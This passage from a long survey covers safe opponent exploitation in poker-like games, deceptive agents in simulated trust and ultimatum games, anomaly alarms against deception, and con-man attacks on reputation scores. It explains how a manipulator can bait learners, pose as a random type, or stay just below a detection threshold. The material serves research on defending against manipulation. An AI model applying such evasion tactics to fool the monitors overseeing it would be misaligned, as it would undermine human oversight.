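In the first hand, the program wins a chip but adds nothing to its account, because the opponent made no mistake. In the second, the opponent loses a chip by calling with the jack, but this deal comes up only once in six hands, so the gift is worth 1/6 of a chip, or 3/18. In the fourth, the opponent calls with the queen, which has become a mistake worth another 3/18, and the program subtracts the 1/18 it was risking. The opponent then starts playing perfectly. Two more hands without a mistake would empty the account, and the program would go back to bluffing.

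Jeary and Turrini prove this in two steps. First, the account can never fall below zero, because the program never plays a strategy that could lose more than the account holds. Second, because τ is the opponent's best strategy consistent with the program's observations, the account never exceeds, on average, what the program has actually gained over the value of the game. After *T* hands, the program's total expected payoff is therefore at least *T* × *v* plus the account's expected balance, and since that balance is never negative, the total is at least *T* × *v*. Over 1,000 hands of Kuhn poker, the first player expects to lose no more than about 56 chips, the same guarantee as equilibrium play.

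This is an exact form of bounded credit. On average, a manipulator can win back no more than it lost through its own mistakes while baiting the program. Bait that loses nothing, such as calling with the queen while the program still bluffs, therefore gives the manipulator nothing to win back.

The account is also very conservative. An opponent who always calls with the jack gives up an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand against the equilibrium strategy, but this is visible to the program in only one hand in six, so the account grows by just 1/36 of a chip per hand.

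Some games have no gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, and every opponent does equally well against it. Even an opponent who always plays rock gives no gifts, so the program can't exploit that opponent under this rule.

### How the account performs

Jeary and Turrini tested three ways of spending the account in two enlarged versions of Kuhn poker, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. Each program played first for 1,000 hands, and they repeated every match 40,000 times. Their *switching* opponent played at random for 100 hands and then played a best response to the program for the remaining 900. These are the results for the game with four bet sizes when the program started from a nearly exact equilibrium strategy:

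| Winnings per 1,000 hands | Random opponent | Switching opponent | Equilibrium opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play throughout | 239 | −18 | −56 |
| Exploit only towards the end | 321 | −29 | −56 |
| Exploit fully when the account covers it | 445 | −7 | −55 |
| Risk up to the whole account in every hand | 583 | 2 | −56 |

Risking the account in every hand more than doubled the winnings against the random opponent and did about 20 chips better than equilibrium play against the switching one. It also cut the loss from 27 chips to 10 against an opponent who strayed only slightly from equilibrium. Against the switching opponent, saving the account for the end was worse than never exploiting at all, probably because by then the opponent had stopped making mistakes and was taking advantage of the program's mistakes.

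The gains were smaller in the game with six cards. In that game, risking the account raised winnings against the random opponent from 141 to 270 and reduced the loss to the switching opponent from 41 to 35. The switching opponent did not choose its bait carefully in either game. Playing at random gives many gifts, while a clever manipulator would look for the mistakes that changed the program's behaviour at the least loss to itself. The proof covers that manipulator too, but the experiments don't show how much the program would still win from it.

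In large games, a program can't use the original method because it has no exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on. Jeary and Turrini instead replace the value of the game with the worst result that the program's own starting strategy allows. They prove that the program never does worse than this on average, a property they call *prime-safety*.

How much this protects the program depends on its starting strategy. Using a strategy for a game with one bet size in the game with four lowered the guaranteed result from −56 to −297 per 1,000 hands. Risking the account still improved the result against the switching opponent from −223 to −155. But a lower guaranteed result also allows the program to take more risk. In the six-card game, a program that started from a strategy designed for three cards won 481 from the random opponent, compared with 270 for the program with the better starting strategy,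 but lost 47 instead of 35 against the switching opponent.

### Accepting a limited loss

A program can exploit an opponent who gives no gifts if it risks a fixed amount of its own payoff. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies algorithms that learn to do about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, while losing at most a constant total compared with a chosen safe strategy, however long the game lasts. This is harder when the program sees only its own payoff after each round. An earlier result had ruled out this guarantee in that setting when the safe strategy always plays the same action, but the paper shows it is possible when the safe strategy plays every action some of the time.

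A simplified version of the paper's algorithm can be shown with rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1. The program starts with a credit of 1 and sees each of the opponent's moves. In each round, it switches from equilibrium play to paper with a probability equal to a tenth of its credit, then adds its expected payoff against the observed move to the credit. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the credit grows by 10% a round, and after 25 rounds the program plays paper every time. The credit can't fall below zero, so the program's expected total loss is never more than 1. Like the learner who doubled its stake at the start, the program risks this loss to find out whether the opponent can be exploited.

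Jeary and Turrini describe an older rule, *safe policy selection*, that adds a small allowance to the account every round. If the allowance is 1/*t* in round *t*, the total is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds. The average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero, so the program is safe in an endless game, but in any finite game it can fall short of the game's value.

Other methods limit the loss in each round instead of the total. A *restricted Nash response* is the program's best strategy if the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays a best response. Suppose the model predicts an opponent who calls every bet in Kuhn poker and never bets. Compared with the equilibrium strategy above, never bluffing earns the program 1/9 of a chip more per hand if the model is right and 1/18 less if the opponent plays a best response. Of these two strategies, never bluffing is better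 when *p* is above 1/3.

This protects the program from losing everything to a slightly wrong model. But the program can still lose 1/18 in any number of hands, and if good evidence for the model raises *p*, a manipulator can supply that evidence without losing anything. The account would have stopped the program from taking the risk until the opponent had lost enough to cover it.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) derives the exact trade-off, in matching pennies, between exploiting a belief about the opponent's type and limiting the loss if that belief is wrong. Suppose the program wins 1 for matching the opponent's coin and loses 1 otherwise. It believes the opponent will play heads, so it plays heads with probability λ and tosses a fair coin the rest of the time. If the belief is right, it earns λ on average when it could have won 1, a shortfall of 1 − λ. If the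 opponent plays tails, it loses λ on average when it could have won 1, a shortfall of 1 + λ. The two shortfalls always add up to 2, and the paper proves that no strategy can reduce one without increasing the other.

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent that does the best for itself does not necessarily do the most harm to the program. Damer and Gini's method, *restricted Stackelberg response with safety*, therefore accounts for three possibilities together. The opponent may behave as predicted, respond in its own best interest to the program's strategy, or do the most harm it can. The program weights the prediction according to its confidence in it, and a safety margin limits how far the program's worst result may fall below its security value.

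In the game of Chicken described earlier, the learner can guarantee 0.25 by yielding, and gets 1 if it insists and the partner yields. If it accepts a margin of 0.05, it can insist a fifth of the time. It then earns 0.6 from a partner who yields as predicted, up from 0.5, and 0.2 from one who always insists. With a margin of 0.25, it can insist every time. A self-interested partner will then yield, and the learner gets 1, but two such learners who meet each other get nothing. The margin protects the learner from mistaken predictions, but a wide one lets it pressure its partners into yielding. LAFF has the fairness standard that this method lacks, but needs far more rounds to apply it.

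In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, Wang, Boularias and colleagues make the guarantee probabilistic. Their program keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one, and chooses its play so that its expected payoff is very probably above the security value. This is a reasonable defence against sampling error but a weaker one against a bait-and-switch, because a set built from the opponent's past play may not contain its next strategy.

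### Safety in games too large to solve

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Programs that play it well, including Libratus, which beat top human players, start from a simplified version of the game and then recalculate their strategy as a hand unfolds. A program can use a model of its opponent when it recalculates.

In 2022, *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* introduced *safe exploitation search*, which lets the program choose any point between its usual cautious search and a full response to its model. The exploitability of the result exceeds that of the program's original plan by at most

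2δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α).

Here α is the weight on the opponent model, δ is the error in the program's estimates of what each situation is worth, and τ measures how far the model departs from equilibrium play. If the model makes some holding twice as likely as at equilibrium, τ is 1. In that case, the bound is 5δ when α = 0.2, compared with 2δ for a program that ignores its model. The bound rises to 20δ when α = 0.3, and there is no bound when α is 1/3 or more.

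The program should therefore trust its model less when the opponent appears to play further from equilibrium. If the model makes a holding ten times as likely as at equilibrium, α has to stay below about 5%. This restricts the program most against the opponents who are usually the most profitable to exploit, but it also limits what a manipulator can gain by feigning an extreme weakness. The bound applies to the strategy within a hand and, unlike the account, doesn't let the program take more risk after the opponent has made costly mistakes.

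*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) criticises earlier methods for remaining vulnerable to modelling errors and deceptive opponents. It proposes a stricter standard, *adaptation safety*, which requires that a program be no more exploitable when it tries to exploit an opponent than when it doesn't. The paper combines this standard with real-time search and reports that, in popular poker games, the resulting method exploits opponents more than previous methods do and is less exploitable itself.

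A manipulator gains nothing extra by baiting a program that meets this standard. The standard restricts the program little in a large game, where its ordinary strategy is already somewhat exploitable and it can adapt without becoming more so. In a small game with an exact solution, the ordinary strategy has no such weakness, so the program could only choose among equilibrium strategies. It would have to turn down risks that, by Ganzfried and Sandholm's account, its gains from the opponent's earlier mistakes already covered.

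### Adapting to one exploiter and meeting another

All these guarantees hold only for games that the program can search or solve. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) studies trained agents in a physics simulator, where exact calculations aren't available. Two agents each controlled part of the same simulated robot, either a swimmer or a four-legged "ant". One earned reward for moving it forward and the other for moving it backward.

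They first trained a group of five policies for each side. They then trained an *exploiter*, an opponent trained only to beat the forward-moving group. The group had never faced this exploiter and had to adapt to it from a record of ten episodes. Meanwhile, a second exploiter started as a copy of the first and kept training against the group as the group changed. Success against the first exploiter measured adaptation, and success against the second measured robustness.

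Shen and How's method adapts by training against an estimate of the opponent. The estimate has to reproduce the recorded moves, stay close to the varied opponents from the original training, and keep searching for weaknesses in the adapting group. Shen and How compared the method with two reference points. Training directly against the first exploiter, which a real program couldn't do, scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness. Training only against the original opponents scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

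| | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three demands | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without staying close to the original opponents | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without looking for weaknesses | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

Policies closely fitted to the first exploiter were easier for the second to exploit. Dropping the link to the original opponents improved adaptation a little but made the policies far less robust, even less so than policies trained directly against the first exploiter. Keeping the link lost about a quarter of the adaptation gain but restored most or all of the robustness.

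The direction of the effect is convincing because it appeared in both robots, but the sizes are less reliable. Shen and How tuned the method against the same two exploiters they used for the final scores, so a new opponent might do better against it. The first exploiter also never changed its behaviour to mislead anyone. The experiment shows that adaptation creates weaknesses another opponent can find, but it didn't include an opponent that created them on purpose.

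### What a program can learn from its opponent's play

A program can be misled even by an opponent that isn't trying to mislead it. *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that existing methods fail to model opponents accurately in small two-player games, even if the opponent never changes its strategy. It argues that researchers must solve this problem before they can hope to model opponents that do change.

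Deviation-Based Best Response shows how such a failure can happen. If the equilibrium strategy raises half the time and the opponent raises 30% of the time, the program models the opponent as raising with its best 30% of hands. An opponent who raises with a random 30% produces the same frequencies, so a program that uses only frequencies can't distinguish the two and will make the same mistake after a million hands as after a hundred.

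Hidden cards cause the same difficulty for the account. An opponent that folds a king to a bluff in Kuhn poker has given a gift. But if the card stays hidden, the program can't credit the gift, because the opponent might have held the queen, which it can fold against the equilibrium strategy without lowering its expected winnings. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much a program can learn in this position without taking unsafe risks. It constructs pairs of opponents that fold equally often overall but with different cards. A program can't tell them apart by keeping to its baseline strategy, however long it plays, but it can by deviating, because its deviations change which hands reach a showdown, where the players reveal their cards.

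In Kuhn poker, this information helped only if the program could take enough risk to use it. With a risk setting of 0.1, the safe response was the same against both opponents. At 0.3, the responses differed, but the benefit was small. Shifting the folding rates by ten percentage points changed the program's payoff by only about 0.002. The paper also finds that a program's potential winnings from a weak opponent almost always depend on publicly observable behaviour, so hidden cards are rarely the main obstacle to safe exploitation.

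*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) combines restricted responses with an explicit check on risk. Its program uses the frequencies of the opponent's actions to propose a response. Before playing that response, it calculates the opponent's best reply in the full game, which gives the exact worst-case loss. The program allows a larger loss when it has more confidence in the evidence. It can also change its strategy between hands.

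The check doesn't depend on the opponent model, so a manipulator who corrupts the model can't hide how exploitable the response is. The manipulator can still influence how confident the program becomes, and so how much loss it accepts. Because the check is an exact calculation, the method only works in games small enough to solve. In full-scale poker, a program would have to simplify the game first, and the check would no longer be exact.

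## Simulated agents that infer a partner's type

A poker program knows what its opponent wants, since each player wins what the other loses. In most other dealings, a learner has to work out from its partner's actions whether the partner is fair or greedy. The standard method is Bayesian. The learner lists the possible *types* of partner, gives each a probability and predicts how each would behave. After every move, it applies the rule

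new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would make this move,

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, simulated such learners in a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. Suppose the investor thinks that a fair trustee makes a generous return 90% of the time and a selfish one 30% of the time, and that the two types are equally likely at the start. (These numbers are illustrative.)

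| Round | What the trustee does | Belief that the trustee is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generous return | 75% |
| 2 | Generous return | 90% |
| 3 | Generous return | 96% |
| 4 | Keeps the money | 79% |
| 5 | Keeps the money | 36% |

The investor applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its model of selfish trustees is wrong. It assumes they are generous at random, whereas this one is generous at first and greedy later. If the investor had known that selfish trustees always begin with three generous returns, those returns would have lowered its belief that the trustee is fair from 50% to 42%, because fair trustees are occasionally stingy.

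### Reasoning about the partner's reasoning

A partner that can predict how the investor will update its beliefs can choose moves that produce the belief the partner wants. Researchers describe this ability in levels. A level −1 agent reacts without a model of its partner. A level-0 agent assumes its partner is at level −1 and infers the partner's type. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0, so it can simulate the partner's updates and see where each move would lead. A level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1 and can anticipate the partner's attempts to steer it.

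In simulations by Hula and colleagues, a level-1 trustee at first returned more than a fair split, then turned greedy. A level-0 investor mistook the trustee for a more fair-minded type until near the end of the game. A level-2 investor stayed unsure of the trustee's type and cut its investments soon after the trustee became greedy.

How far ahead the players planned also mattered. Trustees that looked only two rounds ahead became greedy too early and built up much less trust. A level-2 investor that looked two rounds ahead lost out for almost the whole game to a level-1 trustee that looked seven ahead, even though the investor could in principle understand the deception.

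Reasoning beyond the second level may not help much. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) stops there, citing an earlier finding that first- and second-order reasoners beat shallower opponents but that further levels add little.

### A greedy sender disguised as a random one

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated a manipulator that profits by looking impossible to influence rather than by looking kind. They used a 12-trial ultimatum game. In each trial, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, in steps of 0.1, and the receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing.

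The level-0 receiver considers three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two start by offering almost nothing and raise the offer after a rejection, one up to 0.5 and the other up to 0.9. Against these two, the receiver does best to reject low offers until they improve. Rejecting a random sender's offer has no effect on the next one, so the receiver should accept any offer from that sender.

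A level-1 sender uses this difference by opening with a fairly high offer, which persuades the receiver that the sender is random, and then cutting its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because the low offers never count against its belief that the sender is random. A random sender is as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 as any other particular sequence of twelve.

The bait can be a very small offer. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same game with simple senders that almost never depart from their best move. By its formulas, a greedy sender of either kind opens with 0.1 about once in 22,000 games, while a random sender does so once in 11. A single offer of 0.1 therefore raises the receiver's belief that the sender is random from 33% to about 99.9%.

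In the version by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, the sender ended up with 40% to 70% more than the receiver, under its false belief, expected it to get. That range doesn't measure how much more the sender earned than it would have by bargaining openly.

They also tested a zero-sum game in which one of two payoff tables applies throughout, and only the row player knows which. The entries are the row player's gains and the column player's losses:

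| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player assumes that the three columns are equally likely, so it plays Top under the first table and Bottom under the second. A level-0 column player can therefore infer the table from the row player's moves and choose the column where it loses nothing. But a level-1 row player opens with Bottom under the first table, so the column player infers the second table and chooses Left, which gives the row player 4. Since the players see their payoffs only at the end, the column player doesn't discover its mistake. The average gap between the two players' payoffs was 7 points, out of a possible 8 in one trial.

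A level-2 column player exploits the row player's trick. It recognises that the first table applies, expects the row player to choose Bottom, and chooses Right, which wins it 2 points a trial. The row player can't model a level-2 opponent, so it attributes these choices to random error and continues to lose.

### Why the victim has nothing better to believe

Alon, Barnby and colleagues define a deceptive policy by three conditions. It must earn the deceiver at least as much as any other policy. During some set of trials, it must lead the victim to think that some other type is at least as probable as the deceiver's real one. It must also make the victim act in the deceiver's favour, which they estimate by the victim's shortfall,

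reward received − reward expected under its current beliefs.

A negative number means the victim is doing worse than it expected. The ideal measure would compare the victim's choice with that of an agent that reasons deeply enough to see through the deception, but the victim can't work out what such an agent would do.

More evidence doesn't correct the false belief, because the deceiver's real type isn't on the victim's list. In effect, the victim gives that type a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The probabilities of the listed types must add up to 100%, so the victim becomes confident in the one that fits best, even if it fits poorly. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that these Bayesian probabilities rank the models against each other but don't establish that any of them is correct.

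If the victim adds the missing type, it reasons at a higher level, but an agent one level above that can still manipulate it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues argue that no agent in such a hierarchy can model every level, because the agent would have to contain a model of itself in order to model another agent that fully models it. The clients in Sobel's adviser model avoid this problem because they know from the start how an opportunist plans its lies.

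### An alarm for partners who don't fit

A learner may still notice that its predictions are failing, even if it can't explain why. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) proposed testing for this during play. A learner often can't rule out a type outright, because that type could have made every move seen so far, but it can reject the type once the moves become too improbable taken together. The ℵ-mechanism (named after the Hebrew letter aleph), a defence built by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, uses a similar idea and adds a threat and a check on earnings.

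The first test checks whether the partner's moves look typical of each type on the list. In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers from each type and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. It then compresses the partner's actual sequence the same way. Repeated offers compress much more than random ones, so a sender that keeps offering 0.1 stands out from senders that are truly random. The sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between two percentiles of the simulated ratios, for example the 10th and the 90th for a setting of 0.1.

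The second test compares the receiver's total earnings with the totals it would expect from each type. A receiver that accepts six offers of 0.1 earns 0.6, whereas a random sender would have given it 3 on average. This test also uses a range of percentiles. A manipulator can't easily avoid it, because profiting at the receiver's expense usually leaves the receiver with less than it expected.

A type that fails either test is ruled out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver stops using its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer, a form of grim trigger that costs both players everything they could still have earned. A level-1 sender can simulate the receiver, so it can predict this response and has a reason to avoid it. A manipulator that didn't know about the defensive policy would trigger it without being deterred.

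### Results with the alarm

With the alarm, the sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and make some higher ones. With the first test set to 0.1 and the second to 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender eventually repeated itself too often and set off the alarm, which ended the bargaining.

A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean the receiver is better off. Alon, Barnby and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Against the sender willing to offer up to 0.9, some combinations reduced the receiver's earnings only slightly compared with having no alarm, while others cut them by more than half. The sender with the 0.5 limit took part only when the settings were lenient. These results support the claim of "more equitable outcomes" in the peer-reviewed version, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026), but they are much weaker evidence that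 the alarm increases the receiver's earnings.

In the zero-sum game, the defence protected the level-1 row player from the level-2 column player. Only the first test could work there, because the payoffs were hidden. When the column player's moves stopped looking like those of a level-0 agent, the row player switched to the row with the best worst-case payoff. Under the first table that row is Top, which is also the honest move. The column player responded with Middle, and both then got 0.

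### Staying just below the alarm

A manipulator that can simulate the receiver also knows exactly how much it can take before it triggers the alarm. The table below estimates that amount for the earnings test alone, assuming the receiver accepts all 12 offers. The figures are based on treating a random sender's total as roughly normally distributed and do not come from the paper.

| Setting of the earnings test | Lowest total that passes after 12 trials | Chance that a real random sender fails at that point |
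|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 55% |

A random sender gives a total of 6 on average, while twelve offers of 0.1 total 1.2, so even a lenient test prevents most of the loss in this example. The test caps how far the receiver's earnings can fall behind its expectations. However, the threat cannot deter a manipulator on the last trial, so the manipulator can keep the total just high enough until then and offer nothing at the end. Alon, Barnby and colleagues acknowledge that the defence needs to account for last-minute betrayal.

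Tightening the test gains the receiver little more and makes false alarms much more common. The real false-alarm rate is higher than the rate in the table, because the receiver repeats the test on every trial and never reinstates a type that has failed. At a setting of 0.3, as the algorithm is written, a random sender fails on the first trial unless it offers from 0.3 to 0.7, so it fails 6 times out of 11. In the simulations, strict settings wiped out most of the receiver's earnings from genuinely random senders, which couldn't adjust their offers to avoid the alarm. No combination of settings was best against all the senders.

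Honest partners can also set off the alarm by making a mistake, or because the receiver's model of them is slightly wrong. Even unexpected generosity triggers the earnings test unless the receiver makes the test one-sided. Alon, Barnby and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response than permanent rejection. They didn't test this change, though it seems sensible for a learner that expects to meet unusual but honest partners.

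### Reasoning one level deeper instead

The alternative is to model the deceiver. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated buyers whose choices gave a seller information about what they wanted. Buyers that reasoned about the seller distorted these signals, and sellers that anticipated this learned to reinterpret or ignore them. *AVCORP* (2026) applies this approach to conversation. It examines what a speaker wants the listener to believe and why, and labels statements using a list of 37 deceptive tactics. It also acknowledges that an investigator who models how the deceiver models them starts an escalation.

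Deeper reasoning also causes false alarms. In the 2024 study of paranoia, Alon and colleagues found that a level-2 receiver got better terms from a level-1 sender by pretending to be harder to please. But because it suspected a trick, it took five trials on average to recognise a sender that really was random, versus two for a level-0 receiver.

The level-2 receiver did worse against the simplest greedy senders. These senders opened with offers of almost nothing, which a level-1 sender would never do, so the receiver concluded that they were random and accepted most of their low offers. They would have raised their offers after a rejection, but the receiver rejected too few to learn this.

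## Simulated attacks on trust and reputation scores

The receivers in the ultimatum game compared a sender's offers with a list of possible types. Online markets and computer networks usually just count a partner's good and bad transactions, turn the counts into a score, and trust partners whose score is high enough. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, complain that designers often test such scores only against partners that cheat at random, although a manipulator who chooses when to cheat does much better.

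### Turning a record into a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derive their score from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If a partner has completed *r* good transactions and *s* bad ones, its score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A partner's score is the estimated chance that its next transaction will be good. A new partner starts at 0.5, and a partner with seven good transactions and one bad one has a score of 8/10, or 0.8.

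ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the basic model assumes this chance never changes. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor. Before counting a new transaction, the learner multiplies both old counts by the factor. The table shows the effect for a learner that trusts partners with a score of at least 0.8. (The figures follow from the formula and are not published results.)

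| Forgetting factor | Betrayals in a row before a partner with a long good record drops below 0.8 | Good transactions that a partner with a long bad record needs to reach 0.8 | Good transactions per betrayal for a partner that betrays whenever it reaches 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 164 | 4 or 5 |
| 1 (record of 100 transactions) | 25 | 403 | 4 |

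Faster forgetting helps reformed partners and makes an old record less useful to a manipulator, as it did with the weighted average at the start. But it barely changes the last column, where a partner that keeps returning to the threshold needs four to six good transactions for each betrayal, whatever the factor. The learner also can't keep shortening its memory, because with a factor of 0.5 even a perfect partner never scores above 0.75.

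The figures in the third column also hold only if someone will deal with a partner whose score is low. If every learner insists on a score of 0.8, a reformed partner can't complete the good transactions it needs to raise its score.

### The con-man attack

Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, studied a *con-man* that cooperates a fixed number of times, betrays the learner once and repeats the cycle. They simulated 400 interactions with 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 good transactions per cycle, and tested three scores that run from −1 to 1. Regret and FIRE both average past transactions and give later ones more weight. In FIRE, a transaction loses half its weight with every five that follow. Yu and Singh's score moves up or down after each transaction by an amount that depends on its current level.

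The con-man did well against all three models. Its Regret score settled at 0.66 with 5 good transactions per cycle and at 0.95 with 40. With 20 per cycle, its FIRE score never fell below 0.72 and came close to 1 between betrayals. It eventually earned a trustworthy rating under Yu and Singh's model, but only when it cooperated more than ten times per cycle.

The reason is easiest to see in Yu and Singh's score. Salehi-Abari and White, in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, show that *n* good transactions raise a positive score *T* to

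1 − (1 − *T*)(1 − α)ⁿ,

where α sets how fast trust grows. In the simulation α was 0.05, so each good transaction closed 5% of the remaining gap between the score and 1. A betrayal at a high score doubled the gap. Since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49, 14 good transactions make up for one betrayal, however high the score was before it.

In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, Salehi-Abari and White prove that a con-man can repeat such cycles forever against these three scores and the beta score by betraying the learner each time the con-man's score reaches a target. The next table gives the cycle lengths for a target of 0.8 on the scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.9 on the beta scale.

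| Score | Good transactions per betrayal | What the con-man has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Singh | 3 to 18, depending on the settings | how fast the score rises and falls |
| FIRE | 5 to 8, depending on the length of memory | the length of memory |
| Regret | 9 | only its own target |
| Beta, without forgetting | 9 | only its own target |

These results show that the con-man can keep a high score, but not that it makes a profit. A partner that cooperates 40 times and betrays once is reliable in 40 transactions out of 41, and its ratings average 0.95, the score Regret gave it. If all transactions were worth the same, most learners would accept such a partner. The attack becomes harmful when the con-man saves its betrayals for valuable transactions. Salehi-Abari and White suggest it would do this, but their simulations did not vary the value of transactions.

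### Scores that fall fast and rise slowly

The obvious defence is to punish a betrayal more heavily. In Yu and Singh's score, the number of good transactions needed to make up for a betrayal is

ln(1 + β) / ln(1 − α),

where β is a negative number that sets the penalty. With α at 0.05, changing β from −0.5 to −0.9 raises the price of a betrayal from 14 good transactions to 45. The con-man can then betray the learner only about once in 46 transactions.

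The score doesn't reflect intentions, so an honest partner loses as much for a mistake as a dishonest one does for cheating. With the milder penalty, an honest partner can keep a high score if it fails in fewer than about 7% of transactions. With the harsher one, the limit is about 2%. Any increase in the penalty for a con therefore also lowers the rate of accidents that the learner will tolerate.

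Salehi-Abari and White's own defence, later named AER, starts mild and becomes stricter with each betrayal. It uses both forms of cautious re-trust, smaller stakes and a longer test. In their example, a baker doubles her daily order of 50 kg of flour after ten good shipments from a mill, and the mill then sends bad flour. She cuts the order to 40 kg and requires twice as many good shipments before she will increase it again. After each further betrayal she starts 10 kg lower, and after five she cancels the contract.

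AER applies the longer test to Yu and Singh's score. After each betrayal, it reduces α, so that trust grows more slowly, and moves β closer to −1, so that the next betrayal does more damage. Suppose α starts at 0.1 and β at −0.2, and each betrayal moves β a tenth of the remaining distance to −1. These are settings from Salehi-Abari and White's second set of simulations, and their formulas give:

| Betrayal | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
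|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good transactions needed to recover under AER | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 | 66 | 159 |
| Good transactions needed with fixed settings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A con-man can still regain trust every time, but soon has little reason to. AER works well against brief repentance, and is much more lenient than grim trigger toward a partner that has betrayed only once or twice.

However, AER penalizes long-term partners because α never grows back in this version. An honest partner that slips once in 100 transactions will have slipped about six times after 600. From then on, it needs more good transactions to recover from a slip than it usually completes before the next one, so its score tends to fall.

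The original version lets α recover, but very slowly for a partner with many betrayals. In one simulation the con-man cooperated 20 times per cycle, and after 400 interactions β had reached −0.999. At that level, it would take about 650 good transactions in a row to bring α back to half its starting value. Salehi-Abari and White acknowledge that forgiveness would take a very large number of cooperations. Their simulations contained only con-men, so they don't measure how many honest partners AER would drive away. A softer rule might also restore β after a long clean period, but a patient con-man could then wait out the penalty.

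### On-off behaviour and TrustGuard

Instead of betraying once per cycle, a manipulator can alternate between long periods of good and bad conduct. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, designed a score for peer-to-peer networks that makes this *on-off* behaviour expensive. For each period, it combines three quantities:

score = α*R* + β*H* + γ(*R* − *H*).

Here *R* is the partner's average rating in the current period, *H* is its record over a fixed number of earlier periods, and *R* − *H* measures how suddenly its conduct has changed. The weights are α, β and γ. γ is larger when conduct gets worse than when it improves, so a sudden decline lowers the score more than an equal improvement raises it.

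*H* can be a plain average. Srivatsa and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version that weights each period by 1/*R*, so a period with a rating of 0.1 counts ten times as much as a perfect one. The following example uses weights from one of their tests (α = 0.2, β = 0.8, and γ = 0.05 for improvements or 0.2 for declines) with a record of five periods. The partner alternates between five periods rated 0.1 and five rated 1:

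| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in bad periods, plain average | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Score in bad periods, pessimistic record | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Score in good periods, plain average | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Score in good periods, pessimistic record | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Srivatsa and colleagues measure the manipulator's cost as the average amount by which its score falls short of its actual conduct. In this example, the shortfall is only 0.04 a period with the plain average, because the trust the manipulator gets while cheating nearly makes up for the trust it lacks while behaving well. With the pessimistic record, the shortfall is 0.22.

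The pessimistic record also lowers an honest partner's score more after an accident. If a partner has one bad period and then behaves perfectly, its score is 0.52 for the next five periods, compared with 0.87 under the plain average. After that, the bad period no longer affects the score under either version.

In the simulations, a score based only on current ratings barely penalized an oscillating manipulator. TrustGuard penalized it more, especially with a longer record. The penalties with records of 5, 10 and 15 periods were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02, although Srivatsa and colleagues also gave the long-run record more weight in the test with 15 periods than in the test with 5. They conclude that a manipulator who knows the length of the record would match its cycle to it. The manipulator received the smallest penalty when it changed abruptly at regular intervals. The penalty was 2.28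 times as large when it switched at random intervals and 1.36 times as large when it changed gradually.

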